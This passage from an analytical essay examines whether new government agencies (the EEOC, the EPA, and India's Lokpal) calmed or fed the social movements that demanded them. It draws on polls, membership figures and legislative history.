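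The sociologists Nicholas Pedriana and Robin Stryker argue in *The Strength of a Weak Agency* (2004) that the Commission achieved a great deal even though it lacked the money, staff and legal powers by which researchers usually measure an agency's capacity. In their view, the law itself is a resource, because an agency that reads its statute broadly, and gets the courts to agree, can do much more than one would expect from its budget.

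Title VII did not define discrimination. Most members of Congress probably had in mind an employer who deliberately turned Black applicants away, but deliberate bias is hard to prove. The Commission came to hold that an employer's rule could be discriminatory because of its effects, regardless of intent. After the Motorola case, Congress had written a clause allowing "professionally developed" ability tests. In 1966 the Commission interpreted that clause to protect only tests that measured whether an applicant could do the job.

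According to Pedriana and Stryker, pressure from the civil rights movement then kept the Commission from retreating to a narrower reading. Workers' complaints showed how ordinary rules about tests, diplomas and seniority kept Black employees in the worst jobs. The movement's lawyers took the best cases to court, and the Commission filed briefs supporting them.

The most important of these cases came from a Duke Power plant in North Carolina, where Black employees worked only in the labour department. The company already required a high-school diploma for the better jobs, and on the day Title VII took effect it added two aptitude tests. Thirteen Black workers sued with the help of the Legal Defense Fund. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in their favour, holding that an employer could not use a requirement that disproportionately excluded Black workers unless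 it was related to the job, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The Court added that the Commission's guidelines on tests deserved "great deference", so the Commission helped to shape a rule for every employer the law covered, although it could not issue orders itself.

This explains well how the Commission became influential, but probably underrates the Commission's ordinary resources. Congress gave it $2.25 million for its first budget year, but it spent only about $400,000, mainly because it hired hardly anyone until June 1965. Its budget then grew every year, and by 1968 it had about 380 staff and 13 offices. It also relied on state agencies to investigate some of its complaints. Part of its growing effect may have come from having more investigators.

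The Court's words in *Griggs* may also overstate how far the Commission influenced the judges. Pandya (2026) warns in *The Weak Agency Returns?* that judges write opinions strategically, so an opinion does not always reveal why they read a statute as they do. He suggests instead counting how often lawyers refer to an agency's views in their briefs. The Commission cannot rely on courts to defer to it today, either. Former commissioner Chai Feldblum explained in The Regulatory Review's *Promoting Workplace Equality* (2025) that under a recent Supreme Court decision, judges can ignore agency guidance that does not persuade them.

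*The EEOC's Identity Crisis* (Stemler and Prenkert, 2026) describes how the Commission, in response to a presidential order, abandoned the broad reading of the law that underlies *Griggs*. Workers can still sue under that reading because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. The private right to sue has therefore protected the movement's gains from the Commission as well as from employers.

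### From complaints to stronger powers

Supporters of a stronger Commission soon tried to expand its powers. In April 1966, ten months after the Commission opened, the House passed a bill that would have let it issue orders, but the Senate did not act. In 1970 the Senate passed a similar bill, but the House did not pass it. The NAACP used the backlog it had helped to create as evidence that the Commission needed more power. The Commission made a similar argument, telling Congress that its procedures confused people and put their legal rights at risk.

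The Commission also tried to use other agencies' powers. In December 1970 it asked the Federal Communications Commission, which regulated telephone charges, to refuse AT&T a price increase because the company discriminated against women and minorities. NOW campaigned against AT&T as well. In January 1973 the company agreed to pay about $15 million in lost wages and to raise the pay of many other workers.

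By 1971 the main question in Congress was whether the Commission should issue its own orders or take employers to court. Civil rights groups preferred orders, while employers and the Nixon administration preferred lawsuits. The House narrowly chose lawsuits, and the Senate did the same early in 1972 after another filibuster. The Act that President Nixon signed in March 1972 let the Commission sue private employers and covered firms with as few as 15 workers. It also extended Title VII to most government employees, as vLex's *Civil Rights Act of 1964 78 Stat. 241* notes.

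By 1971, civil rights groups had changed their view of private lawsuits. In 1964 they had put their hopes in the agency and doubted that individual workers could enforce much. Since then the agency had struggled, private cases had far exceeded the groups' expectations, and judges had tended to interpret the law in workers' favour. The groups therefore fought to keep workers' own right to sue alongside the Commission's new power.

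The Commission waited seven years for the power to sue, nearly as long as the nine years railroad shippers waited for the Hepburn Act. The existence of a commission may have slowed reform in both cases, but that is less likely here because the House was ready to act within a year, on the bill of 1966. The obstacle was the Senate, where opponents had also blocked fair employment laws when there was no permanent commission to reassure people.

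### Why failure brought people in

Anyone who believed an employer had discriminated could file a complaint with the EEOC, whereas the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency gave ordinary people nothing comparable to do. A right to complain lets people pursue a general injustice as a personal case, and it gives organisers something specific to ask of them. Complaints also produce records, so when the Commission received four times as many complaints as it expected, campaigners had a figure to show Congress.

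Access to the courts mattered at least as much, because without it workers caught in the backlog could not have taken their cases further. Many state commissions had stronger formal powers than the EEOC, but the commission generally controlled the case and the worker could not take it to a judge. Herbert Hill, the NAACP's labour director, argued in 1964 that twenty years of state commissions had largely failed. Their failures led to far fewer lawsuits than were filed after 1965. The comparison is imperfect, since the civil rights movement was also much stronger by then.

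Edelman expected official symbols to calm people only where they could not easily check the results. Anyone who opened a newspaper could see that job listings were still divided by sex, and a worker who had waited 16 months for an answer knew that the Commission had not protected him. This is one reason the Commission reassured so few of the people who dealt with it. In March 1966 about fifty Mexican American leaders walked out of its conference in Albuquerque, partly because the Commission had no Mexican American member. Johnson appointed Vicente Ximenes to it the next year.

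The sex provision helps show what existing organisations contributed. Women had the same rights to complain and sue as Black workers from the start, and they filed thousands of complaints without a national organisation devoted to the issue. But the Commission often set their cases aside for months while its lawyers decided what the law meant, whereas it answered letters from the NAACP more quickly. It changed its policy on job columns only after NOW had campaigned for two years. Individuals could therefore use the complaint system without an organisation behind them, but they could hardly change the Commission's policy. This difference also matters in studies of women's policy agencies in other countries.

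Meyer's suggestion that movements based on race or gender mobilise when government includes them fits this case only in part. The law included women and gave them rights, but the Commission then ignored them. NOW's founders seem to have needed both the law, which gave them a legitimate claim, and the Commission's neglect, which gave them a reason to organise.

### What fell after 1965

The political scientist Shep Melnick (2011) writes that the salience of civil rights plummeted after 1965. The number of large marches also fell, and two of the groups that had organised much of the direct action, the Congress of Racial Equality and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, lost supporters and money. Activity over job discrimination, however, mostly increased.

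| Activity | After 1965 |
|---|---|
| Large civil rights marches | Fell |
| Groups specialising in direct action | Shrank or split |
| Complaints to the Commission | Nearly doubled between its first and fourth years |
| Private job discrimination lawsuits | Grew beyond what civil rights groups had expected |
| National women's organisations | Grew from NOW's founding in 1966 |
| Bills to strengthen the Commission | Passed the House in 1966, the Senate in 1970 and both in 1972 |

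Historians disagree about why the marches declined. The Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act of August 1965 had removed the most visible southern targets. From 1966 the movement split over Black Power, and the more radical groups lost many white donors as a result. Riots in northern cities frightened white voters, and politicians exploited the backlash that Melnick describes. The Vietnam War competed for attention, and the FBI harassed activists. In April 1968 an assassin killed Martin Luther King Jr.

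The Commission is unlikely to have been the main cause of the decline in protest. Most of the famous southern marches had been about segregation and voting, which were outside its remit, and most civil rights groups considered it toothless. The Watts riot in Los Angeles broke out less than six weeks after it opened. Protests over jobs also continued, and in 1969 demonstrators closed building sites in Chicago and Pittsburgh to demand that unions admit Black workers. It is more plausible that the two Acts together left fewer people with a reason to march by ending much legal segregation. Demobilisation would then have resulted from real success rather than symbolic reassurance.

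Some protest over jobs may nevertheless have moved into the complaint system. In the early 1960s local groups used pickets and boycotts to win hiring agreements from shops and banks. After 1965 a person with the same grievance could file a complaint with the Commission. Nobody knows how many people complained instead of protesting. *Equal Employment Opportunity and the Mobilization of Law* treats the victories in Congress and the Supreme Court as only one step in the movement's fight, after which supporters had to use the law they had won. Complaints were also much less public than pickets, because Title VII forbade the Commission to disclose charges. The Commission's failures became a political issue largely because the NAACP and NOW publicised them.

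## Pollution: the Environmental Protection Agency of 1970

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had strong legal powers within a month of opening, whereas the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission waited seven years for the power to take employers to court. The EPA opened in December 1970, less than eight months after Earth Day, when millions of Americans turned out to show their concern about pollution. The national environmental groups gained members, money and lawyers for most of the next twenty years. The trend in public concern is less clear, because some polls show it collapsing after 1970 and others show it rising.

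### Earth Day and the new agency

Time magazine estimated that about twenty million Americans took part in Earth Day on 22 April 1970. According to the encyclopedia entry *Environmental Movement*, 100,000 people filled Fifth Avenue in New York, and the organisers thought 1,500 colleges and 10,000 schools had joined in. Senator Gaylord Nelson of Wisconsin had proposed the day as an environmental version of the teach-ins against the Vietnam War. *Protecting the Environment* (1981), an official history by the Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, recounts that Congress closed down because so many politicians were giving speeches.

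There was hardly any organised campaign against pollution at the time. Macmillan's *The Prehistory of Earth Day* describes the Environmental Defense Fund, essentially a handful of lawyers and scientists, as the only "environmental" organisation of the late 1960s. The Natural Resources Defense Council was a month old on Earth Day. Older groups such as the Sierra Club and the Audubon Society had members but had mostly worked to protect wilderness and wildlife.

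President Nixon created the EPA through an executive-branch reorganisation that combined pollution offices from several departments. Most Earth Day participants wanted cleaner air and water rather than any particular agency, much as the farmers who got a commission in 1887 had wanted lower freight rates.

On 31 December 1970 Nixon signed amendments to the Clean Air Act that gave the new agency much of its power. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, note that the amendments moved responsibility for air pollution to the EPA from the Public Health Service. The main provisions worked like this:

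1. The EPA set national limits for the most common air pollutants, at levels meant to protect public health.
2. Each state wrote a plan for meeting those limits.
3. The EPA approved the plan or imposed one of its own.
4. If a factory broke the plan, the EPA could order it to comply or take it to court.
5. Any citizen could sue a polluter, or sue the EPA itself for failing to carry out a duty that the law imposed on it.

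Because the EPA could make firms change their practices, a fall in activism after 1970 might mean that people had got what they wanted. Resources for the Future, a research institute, reported that average concentrations of sulphur dioxide and airborne particles had fallen by about 20 per cent since 1970, though there was less progress on pollutants from cars.

An earlier federal programme was much closer to a body without decision powers. Under an Act of 1955, the government could fund research and training on air pollution but could not set or enforce standards. Congress added limited powers in 1963, 1965 and 1967. The programme had existed for fifteen years by the first Earth Day, and it did not prevent the surge of 1970. This is only modest evidence against the claim, because few people had campaigned for the programme and there was hardly any movement for it to calm.

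### Downs's forecast

The economist Anthony Downs thought that the surge in public interest would pass. *Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes a five-stage "issue-attention cycle", in which public interest in a problem rises and then falls while the problem remains largely unsolved.

1. *Pre-problem.* The problem exists, and may be at its worst, but only experts and a few interest groups are worried about it.
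2. *Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.* A dramatic event alerts the public, and people are confident that the country can solve the problem quickly if it tries.
3. *Realising the cost.* People discover that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Smog, for example, comes largely from cars that people want to drive.
4. *Gradual decline of public interest.* Some people become discouraged, some avoid a subject that upsets them, and others are simply bored. By then another issue is usually entering its second stage.
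5. *Post-problem.* The issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals. But the institutions that governments created during the second stage almost always persist, and they often have some effect after the public has moved on.

Downs thought that an issue was likely to go through the cycle if a minority suffered from it much more than most people did, if the arrangements that caused it benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it was not exciting in itself. He thought the environment was about halfway through by 1972. He expected interest to decline, but more slowly than it had for problems such as poverty, because pollution was visible and threatened almost everyone, the public could blame a small number of companies for it, and much of the cost of reducing it would appear in prices rather than taxes.

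Forecasts of this kind had already failed once. In 1969 two specialists in environmental politics, Richard Cooley and Geoffrey Wandesforde-Smith, reported suggestions in Washington that public concern about the "environmental crisis" had peaked. That seemed reasonable because the Vietnam War dominated the news, but Earth Day took place the following spring.

In Downs's theory, people lose interest because of costs, boredom and competing issues, and would do so whether or not the government had created an agency, whereas in Edelman's theory the agency itself quiets them. Both predict less public attention after 1970, so a decline alone could not show which was right. But Edelman's theory implies that people should feel safer, while Downs's allows for people who still consider the problem serious but no longer pay attention to it.

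Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, point out that Downs did not make clear whether the public realises the cost before or after the government acts. The order matters because a new programme does not disappear when the public loses interest. To test his idea, Peters and Hogwood coded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the federal government created, replaced or abolished an office.

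Reorganisation had a clear peak decade in almost every policy area. The peaks came during the period of greatest public concern or just after it, which supports the view that governments tend to act when attention is about to fall. In five areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it. The environment peaked too late for that comparison. Of the 11 environmental changes in the 1960s, 9 created something new, but only 6 of the 22 between 1970 and mid-1982 did, because the government had mostly moved on to rearranging what it had already built.

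### What the polls measured

The polls on pollution seem to contradict one another, because they asked different questions.

| What people said | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air and water pollution should be one of government's top three concerns | 17% (1965) | 53% (April 1970) | Resources for the Future |
| Pollution is among the country's important domestic problems (in their own words) | 1% (May 1969) | 25% (May 1971) | Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations |
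| Air pollution is "very serious" | 34% (1973) | 66% (autumn 1976) | Resources for the Future |
| Water pollution is "very serious" | 40% (1973) | 67% (autumn 1976) | Resources for the Future |
| Government spends too much on the environment | 7% (1973) | 11% (1977) | Resources for the Future |

When Harris pollsters asked people to name the two or three biggest problems facing them, the share who mentioned pollution dropped sharply after 1970, so Downs was right on that measure. But when pollsters asked about pollution directly, the share who called it very serious nearly doubled in three years.

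The National Research Council's *Linking Science and Technology to Society's Environmental Goals* (1996) explains the difference using environmental attitudes researcher Robert Cameron Mitchell's distinction between an issue's salience and strength of opinion, meaning how far people regard it as a national concern and want something done. After 1970 the environment became less salient, but there is no sign that strength of opinion fell comparably.

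These results fit poorly with the theory of symbolic reassurance, because people noticed that the government was acting and still worried. In 1976 nearly six in ten believed that the country was making progress against air and water pollution, yet more people than before considered pollution very serious. But the series starts in 1973, so it cannot show whether concern fell between 1970 and 1973 and then recovered.

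Other causes could explain why pollution lost salience. Resources for the Future blames the energy crisis, inflation, unemployment, and a lack of prominent news coverage after 1972. All of these could have happened without the EPA, though the press may have lost interest partly because the laws had passed.

Concern did not fade in the longer run either. Dunlap and Scarce (1991), in *Environmental problems and protection*, reviewed national polls and found that support for environmental protection had persisted and recently risen substantially. How much people would pay for it is less certain. In a 1977 poll, 68 per cent preferred higher prices and taxes to more pollution. Melnick (2011), in *Power to the People or to the Professionals*, objects that people overwhelmingly refuse when pollsters propose significantly higher petrol or electricity prices. People accept a cost in principle more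 easily than an increase in a particular bill, which is roughly what Downs meant by his third stage.

### Crowds, members and money

Earth Day is a poor baseline for measuring protest because any ordinary year would look quiet by comparison. It lasted a single day, most participants had to do very little, and thousands of schools took part as an activity for their pupils. Its large-scale revival in 1990, for which organisers claimed some 200 million participants worldwide, is not evidence that the movement had been inactive in between.

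Protest also moved to nuclear power. In 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 people who had occupied the site of a planned reactor at Seabrook, New Hampshire, and in September 1979 nearly 200,000 people attended a rally in New York. These protests show that Americans were still demonstrating about environmental dangers. But because another agency licensed reactors, the protests are weak evidence of whether the EPA had calmed people on the issues it did control.

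The membership records of the older national groups are easier to compare. UC Santa Barbara's *Lecture Notes on Environmental Issues* reproduces figures that the writer Kirkpatrick Sale collected.

| Group | First figure (year) | 1970 | 1980 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon Society | 41,000 (1962) | 81,500 | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| Izaak Walton League | 52,000 (1966) | 53,600 | 52,000 | 50,000 |
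| National Wildlife Federation | 271,000 (1966) | 540,000 | 818,000 | 5.6 million |
| Sierra Club | 20,000 (1959) | 113,000 | 165,000 | 650,000 |
| Wilderness Society | 27,000 (1962) | 54,000 | 50,000 | 350,000 |

The National Wildlife Federation's last figure almost certainly reflects a different way of counting, since the Institute for Social Ecology, an activist school, gives it nearly one million members at about the same time. The other four groups together had 302,100 members in 1970, 667,000 in 1980 and 1,650,000 in 1991. Some people belonged to more than one group, so these totals overstate the number of individuals who had joined.

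Membership of the four national groups more than doubled in the EPA's first decade, but the Audubon Society accounted for 318,500 of the 364,900-member increase. The other three together grew by only 21 per cent, and two of them shrank. The groups had also been growing quickly before 1970, when the Sierra Club's membership had more than quintupled in eleven years. The figures therefore show that the national groups as a whole did not shrink after the EPA opened, but not that the agency sped up recruitment.

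Budgets grew even faster than membership. The Institute for Social Ecology puts the combined budget of the ten largest groups at less than $10 million in 1965, $218 million in 1985 and $514 million in 1990. Consumer prices roughly quadrupled between 1965 and 1990, so the real increase was more than twelvefold. Most of the key national groups employed professional staff, and the National Academies' *Soviet-American Dialogue in the Social Sciences* counts almost 90 full-time lobbyists in Washington by 1985.

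New organisations also appeared. By 1991 the Environmental Defense Fund had 150,000 members and the Natural Resources Defense Council 170,000. The *Codebook for Encyclopedia of Associations Data on Environmental Groups*, which accompanies a dataset of 461 groups taken from a national directory, warns that part of the apparent growth in the number of groups comes from the directory's listings becoming more complete each year. Founding dates help to correct for this because they show which groups existed before the directory listed them.

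### How an agency builds its own supporters

Bernstein, whose life cycle of regulators begins with supporters drifting away, assumed that an agency could do little about it. But the political scientist Paul Sabatier thought that an agency could recruit supporters for itself. In *Social movements and regulatory agencies* (1975), he used case studies to examine when an agency is likely to build a constituency, and when that constituency can keep watch on the agency after the public has lost interest.

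His main federal case was the National Air Pollution Control Administration, which handled air pollution before the EPA took over. The Air Quality Act of 1967 left it weak. It could define air quality regions and publish scientific criteria, but the states set the standards after public hearings. Companies could send engineers and lawyers to these hearings, but residents usually had neither. State officials who heard mostly from industry had little reason to choose strict limits.

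The federal officials responded with a citizen participation programme, which Sabatier had studied for his doctorate. It supported workshops where local groups learned how the standards worked and how to testify about them. After a workshop, a resident who had never heard of sulphur dioxide before could ask the state for a specific limit on it. The agency could not impose that limit itself, but it could help to build public demand for it.

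Sabatier (1977) concludes in *Regulatory Policy-Making* that the federal officials and Senator Edmund Muskie, who led on pollution in the Senate, were willing to adopt an aggressive policy after they had made extensive efforts to mobilise supporters. He uses this to criticise a well-known 1970 report in which Ralph Nader's researchers condemned the officials and Congress for timidity. The researchers never acknowledged that almost no organised group had supported stricter regulation earlier, so an official who pushed for it would have risked both his agency and his career.

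The steelmaking city of Gary, Indiana, is an example of regulation without a constituency. According to a 1962 federal study, Gary had the worst air in the country. U.S. Steel, which had founded the city, did not need to fight an ordinance, because officials worried about what the company might do if they passed one. The Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations quotes a campaigner who said, "If only there had been a fight," and complained that executives would nod sympathetically and do nothing.

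Sabatier also examined Illinois, where supporters seem to have been only part of the explanation. The state's 1963 law required officials to protect the air while maintaining maximum employment and full industrial development. Under the 1970 law, they instead had to restore, protect and enhance the environment and make polluters bear the cost. A new Pollution Control Board could impose fines without first going to a trial court. State officials became much more aggressive after 1970, which Sabatier attributes substantially to the wording of the statutes. Public pressure presumably helped to produce the new law, but officials could then cite the law when companies complained.

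His 1977 article also helps with the second question, about keeping watch. A visible agency attracts news coverage, which lets groups with little money follow what it does. A vague law makes the agency harder to follow, because it moves difficult decisions there from the legislature, and companies are usually better organised at the agency. Citizens also need a legal right to take part in decisions and to appeal against them.

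The Clean Air Act gave them that right, and they soon used it. In 1972 the Sierra Club sued the EPA for approving state plans that would let clean air become dirtier as long as it stayed within the national limits. A federal judge ruled for the Club, an equally divided Supreme Court left the ruling in place, and Congress wrote the principle into the law in 1977. *The institutionalization of citizen participation in the Clean Air Act* (1975) studied how these groups used lawsuits, lobbying and the press, and how changes in the rules on tax, who may sue and who pays the lawyers affected them. A group that could recover its legal costs could afford to monitor the agency for years without needing another mass event like Earth Day.

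This was partly deliberate. *Strange Bedfellows* (1998) reports that reformers of the 1960s and 1970s knew the theories of capture and looked for ways to protect the EPA from it. Because the theory was well enough known to affect the institutions it described, later agencies are not an entirely fair test of it.

Sabatier's cases do not prove that agencies in general can keep their supporters. He published his first article less than five years after the EPA opened, too soon to tell whether its constituency would last. He also studied officials who wanted to regulate aggressively, whereas an agency head who is content with industry has no reason to train industry's critics.

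### Attack and recruitment

The EPA's supporters faced a hard test in 1981, when President Reagan appointed Anne Gorsuch to run the agency. She wanted to reduce regulation and accepted deep budget cuts, and the agency's workforce fell by about a sixth between 1980 and 1983. Meanwhile, James Watt, the interior secretary, was trying to open more public land to mining and drilling. The Sierra Club helped collect more than a million signatures on a petition for Watt's removal.

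Membership rose quickly in some groups. The Sierra Club had about 346,000 members by 1983, roughly twice as many as in 1980, and the Wilderness Society doubled to about 100,000. This growth came during a severe recession, when people might have been expected to save on subscriptions, so it supports the idea that a threat mobilises people more effectively than an invitation from government does. It also fits well with Meyer's suggestion that middle-class movements mobilise when government shuts them out.

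But the growth was uneven. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council, which did much of the legal work on pollution, grew by only about a tenth. The groups that grew most were known for defending wild land, and their recruitment letters featured Watt prominently. Many of the new members may have joined to protect forests and parks rather than the EPA.

The agency nevertheless had defenders. Former officials publicised the cuts, environmental groups supplied information to congressional committees, and the House of Representatives cited Gorsuch for contempt in December 1982 after she withheld documents about toxic waste sites. She resigned in March 1983. Reagan replaced her with William Ruckelshaus, the agency's first head, who had a reputation for enforcing the law.

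The threat of 1981 to 1983 does not explain all the growth of the 1980s. The budget of the ten largest groups more than doubled between 1985 and 1990, after Gorsuch and Watt had left office. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 and the publicity for Earth Day 1990 probably brought in many members late in the decade. Groups had also become much better at raising money by post, which would have increased their income under almost any president. Dowie (1995) reports in *The Fourth Wave* that the membership of most large national organisations more than doubled during the 1980s but had levelled off by the mid-1990s.

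A second and larger retrenchment began in 2025. In July, the EPA announced that its workforce had fallen by almost a quarter since January, from 16,155 to 12,448. It also proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, on which its climate rules depended. Some of the earliest organised opposition came from inside the agency. More than 170 employees signed their names to a public declaration of dissent, and the EPA placed about 140 staff on leave.

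It is too early to say whether members and donors have responded as they did in 1981. Environmental groups have challenged many of the decisions in court, but they already had the lawyers to do this, so the lawsuits do not show that the groups have gained members. The Sierra Club, which gained a lot from the fight with Watt, was in turmoil over its leadership in 2025 and dismissed its executive director that August.

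### Professionals and neighbours

Critics of the national groups reply that this growth is beside the point, because professional advocacy by paid lawyers, scientists and fundraisers replaced volunteers and local activism. A member who posts a cheque once a year never meets other members and has no say in what the lawyers do. If the critics are right, the EPA could have demobilised ordinary people even as the organisations grew, because it gave the professionals a purpose and officials to deal with.

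Regulation became more technical. Melnick writes that by the mid-1980s a "regulatory blitzkrieg" had turned into "political trench warfare" between two well-organised sides. A newcomer to air pollution policy first had to learn a long list of abbreviations for standards and permits. In 1977 Congress had added what McCubbins and colleagues call an intricate redefinition of the EPA's rulemaking procedures. Each procedure gave professional groups another chance to object, but a resident living near a smoking factory would have needed help to use it.

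Large groups also received most of the money. The Institute for Social Ecology repeats an estimate by the journalist Mark Dowie that the 25 largest organisations received 70 per cent of roughly $3 billion in annual contributions, an average of $84 million each. The rest went to some 10,000 smaller groups, which averaged $90,000 each. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the ten largest groups' combined budget of $514 million in 1990, so the two figures probably cover different years or kinds of organisation. Neither figure is evidence that local groups had once received more.

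Local activism continued after the EPA was created. In 1978 residents of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls built around a chemical dump, organised to demand that the government move them. In May 1980 some of them held two EPA officials in a house for several hours, and two days later President Carter declared an emergency that allowed more families to leave. In 1982 police arrested more than 500 people in Warren County, North Carolina, who were trying to block lorries carrying contaminated soil to an EPA-approved landfill in a mostly Black community.

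These campaigns are evidence against the idea that professionals had replaced local activists, since the campaigns grew at the same time as the Washington offices. But they also support part of the complaint, because the national groups often took no part in them. In 1991 Michael Fischer, who ran the Sierra Club, told a meeting of activists of colour that his organisation had been "conspicuously missing from the battles for environmental justice". The people at Love Canal and in Warren County had built their own groups because they lived next to the waste.

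In 1995, Dowie concluded that the national groups had come nowhere near achieving the aims written into their own laws, such as halting environmental degradation before the end of the century. He put his hopes in a newly energised grassroots movement. His criticism is more about what the professionals achieved than about whether people remained active. The air had also become cleaner in several respects.

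## Corruption in India: the Lokpal, 2011 to the present

A Lokpal is an ombudsman, an independent public body that investigates complaints of corruption against ministers, members of parliament and civil servants. In 2011 huge crowds in India demanded one. Parliament passed a law to create it in December 2013, but it had no members until March 2019. The Lokpal could not investigate complaints during those five years, so any effect on the campaign must have come from the law or from the promise of one, but the crowds had already gone by the time the law passed.

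### What the campaign wanted

LiveLaw's *Lokpal finally* traces the idea of a Lokpal to the 1960s, when a commission on administrative reform recommended creating one. Several governments introduced bills, but none became law. By late 2010 the news was full of scandals over mobile-phone licences and contracts for the Commonwealth Games. A group of activists called India Against Corruption wrote its own bill, the Jan Lokpal (people's Lokpal) Bill. Its figurehead was Anna Hazare, a 73-year-old former soldier who had campaigned for village development and for the right to see government records.

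The Foundation for Democratic Reforms' *Reference material* (2025) includes an early version of the activists' bill. The bill proposed a chairperson and ten members who could investigate anyone from the prime minister to a clerk, cancel a corrupt contract, blacklist the company that had won it, and punish officials who ignored their orders.

The draft bill also dealt with everyday grievances. Every public office would have to publish what it owed citizens and by when. An official who missed a deadline, such as one for issuing a passport, could lose at least 250 rupees of salary for each day of delay, and the applicant would receive the money. This part of the bill gave ordinary supporters a personal stake in it, because a great many Indians had waited months for a document and few would ever have evidence against a minister.

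Other campaigners against corruption disliked Hazare's draft. The National Campaign for People's Right to Information, a transparency group, thought it concentrated too much power in one body and wrote a rival bill. Prajnya's *Lokpal Debate*, a chart of the proposals in August 2011, compares the government's draft, Hazare's and the transparency group's. Advocates of reform were therefore divided before the government had conceded much.

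### From fasting to elections

Hazare began a hunger strike in Delhi on 5 April 2011. Within days the government agreed to draft a law jointly with his nominees, which gave the movement official acceptance but no change in policy. PRS Legislative Research's *Lokpal Act* describes the joint drafting as inconclusive, and in August the government introduced its own bill.

On 16 August police arrested Hazare shortly before he was due to start a second fast. Protests spread across the country, the authorities released him, and he fasted at the Ramlila Maidan, a large open ground in Delhi. On 27 August Parliament accepted three of his demands in principle: a charter of citizens' entitlements, coverage of junior officials, and similar ombudsmen in the states. He ended the fast the next day.

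According to the Lokpal's *Annual Report 2021-22*, the government withdrew its first bill, then introduced a revised one on 22 December, which the lower house passed on 27 December. Hazare started a third fast that day, this time in Mumbai. He ended it early because he was ill, and he called off a plan for supporters to fill the jails. The upper house then adjourned without voting on the bill.

Turnout had fallen sharply by then. Press estimates put the crowds at the Ramlila Maidan in the tens of thousands on the busiest days, while the Mumbai fast drew a few thousand people to a ground that could hold many more. These figures are rough guesses and leave out the marches in other cities, but the difference is too large to be a counting error.

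Hazare's colleagues fasted again in Delhi in July 2012, and he joined them after a few days. The crowds were mostly small, and Parliament did not act. On 3 August the group ended the fast and announced that it would enter politics. Arvind Kejriwal, a former tax official who had done much of the organising, wanted to found a party, but Hazare wanted to stay out of elections and soon broke with him. Kejriwal and his allies founded the Aam Aadmi (Common Man) Party on 26 November 2012.

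In December 2013 the new party won 28 of the 70 seats in Delhi's assembly. Two days after the result, Hazare began another fast in his home village of Ralegan Siddhi. The upper house passed the Lokpal bill on 17 December, and the lower house agreed to its changes a day later. The move into party politics may have done more to get the law passed than Hazare's last fast did. The street protests had been weak for two years, while the upper house voted nine days after the Delhi result, with a national election due in months. PRS Legislative Research, which analyses bills for legislators, credits the law's passage to continued civic engagement, which may be true in general.

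### What Parliament passed

*The Lokpal and Lokayuktas Act, 2013* (Ministry of Law and Justice, 2014) gave the campaigners more than they might have expected on two of the four main points in dispute and much less on the other two.

| | Activists' draft, 2011 | Act of 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Prime minister, ministers, members of parliament, senior judges and all central government staff | The same, except judges; the prime minister only with large exceptions; also many non-governmental organisations |
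| Control of investigators | The federal police's anti-corruption branch moves to the Lokpal | The Lokpal supervises the federal police only in cases it refers to them |
| Power to prosecute | The Lokpal decides, without government permission | The Lokpal decides, and its own prosecution wing takes the case to a special court |
| Appointment | A committee made up mostly of judges and heads of independent bodies, after public nominations | The prime minister, the Speaker, the leader of the opposition, the chief justice or another judge, and one jurist |

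The government made some concessions on coverage. According to PRS Legislative Research's *All you wanted to know about the Lokpal Bill*, the government's earlier bill had covered only the most senior grade of official, whereas the Act covered officials down to the lowest grade. But the Lokpal cannot examine the prime minister's conduct in foreign relations, security, public order, atomic energy or space. An inquiry into the prime minister on any other subject needs the approval of at least two-thirds of the Lokpal's members and is held in private. The Act also covers organisations that receive more than a million rupees a year from abroad, including some of the activists' own groups. It dropped everyday grievances, since a complaint has to allege a crime under the anti-corruption law.

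The bill made it easier to prosecute officials. Investigators had previously needed the government's permission to pursue many of them, and PRS Legislative Research's *The Lokpal and Lokayuktas Bill, 2011* notes that the bill removed that requirement.

The campaigners lost on the Lokpal's independence. The Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), the federal police agency that handles most big corruption cases, remained under the government. Under the Act, as reproduced by the legal website CourtBook, the Lokpal may direct the CBI only in matters it has referred to the agency, and may not require it to settle a case in a particular way. The Lokpal's chairperson chooses the directors of inquiry and prosecution, but only from names the government supplies. Das (2013), in *Lokpal vs Jan Lokpal*, adds that the law had no provision to protect whistleblowers.

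The Lokpal has much stronger legal powers than most of the bodies in the earlier cases. It can order investigations and authorise prosecutions, although only a court can convict. Its weakness was that it relied on the government to staff it, the same government it was supposed to watch.

### A promise, a party and an Act

Some observers blame the decline on the government's concession. The movement's supporters, who ranged from followers of yoga gurus and Hindu nationalists to left-wing lawyers, agreed on little besides its one demand, a strong Lokpal. Once Parliament had accepted the idea in principle, they were left arguing about who should control the CBI and who should sit on a committee, and it is hard to draw large crowds over such questions. Supporters who had mainly wanted politicians to listen could reasonably think they had won.

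The dates fit this reading fairly well. Turnout fell between August and December 2011, after the resolution but before any law was passed. The resolution was not binding and the government gave up nothing by it, so if it calmed people, it did so only through symbolic reassurance.

But the decline had other possible causes besides the resolution. August had been an extraordinary peak, so some fall was almost certain. The winter fast took place in a different city. Over the autumn, newspapers had reported allegations about the leaders' expenses and unpaid dues, and the leaders had campaigned against the ruling Congress party in a by-election, which made them look partisan to some supporters. The public may also have tired of fasts after watching two long ones in five months.

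If people went home because they trusted Parliament's promise, they should have come back when Parliament broke it. The upper house adjourned without a vote on 29 December 2011, live on national television, and the bill then went to another committee. Yet the fast of July 2012 drew mostly modest crowds. Either the promise was not the main reason people left, or a scattered coalition doesn't reassemble once the reason it scattered is gone. The evidence cannot show which is true, though the second would fit the idea that a concession does lasting damage.

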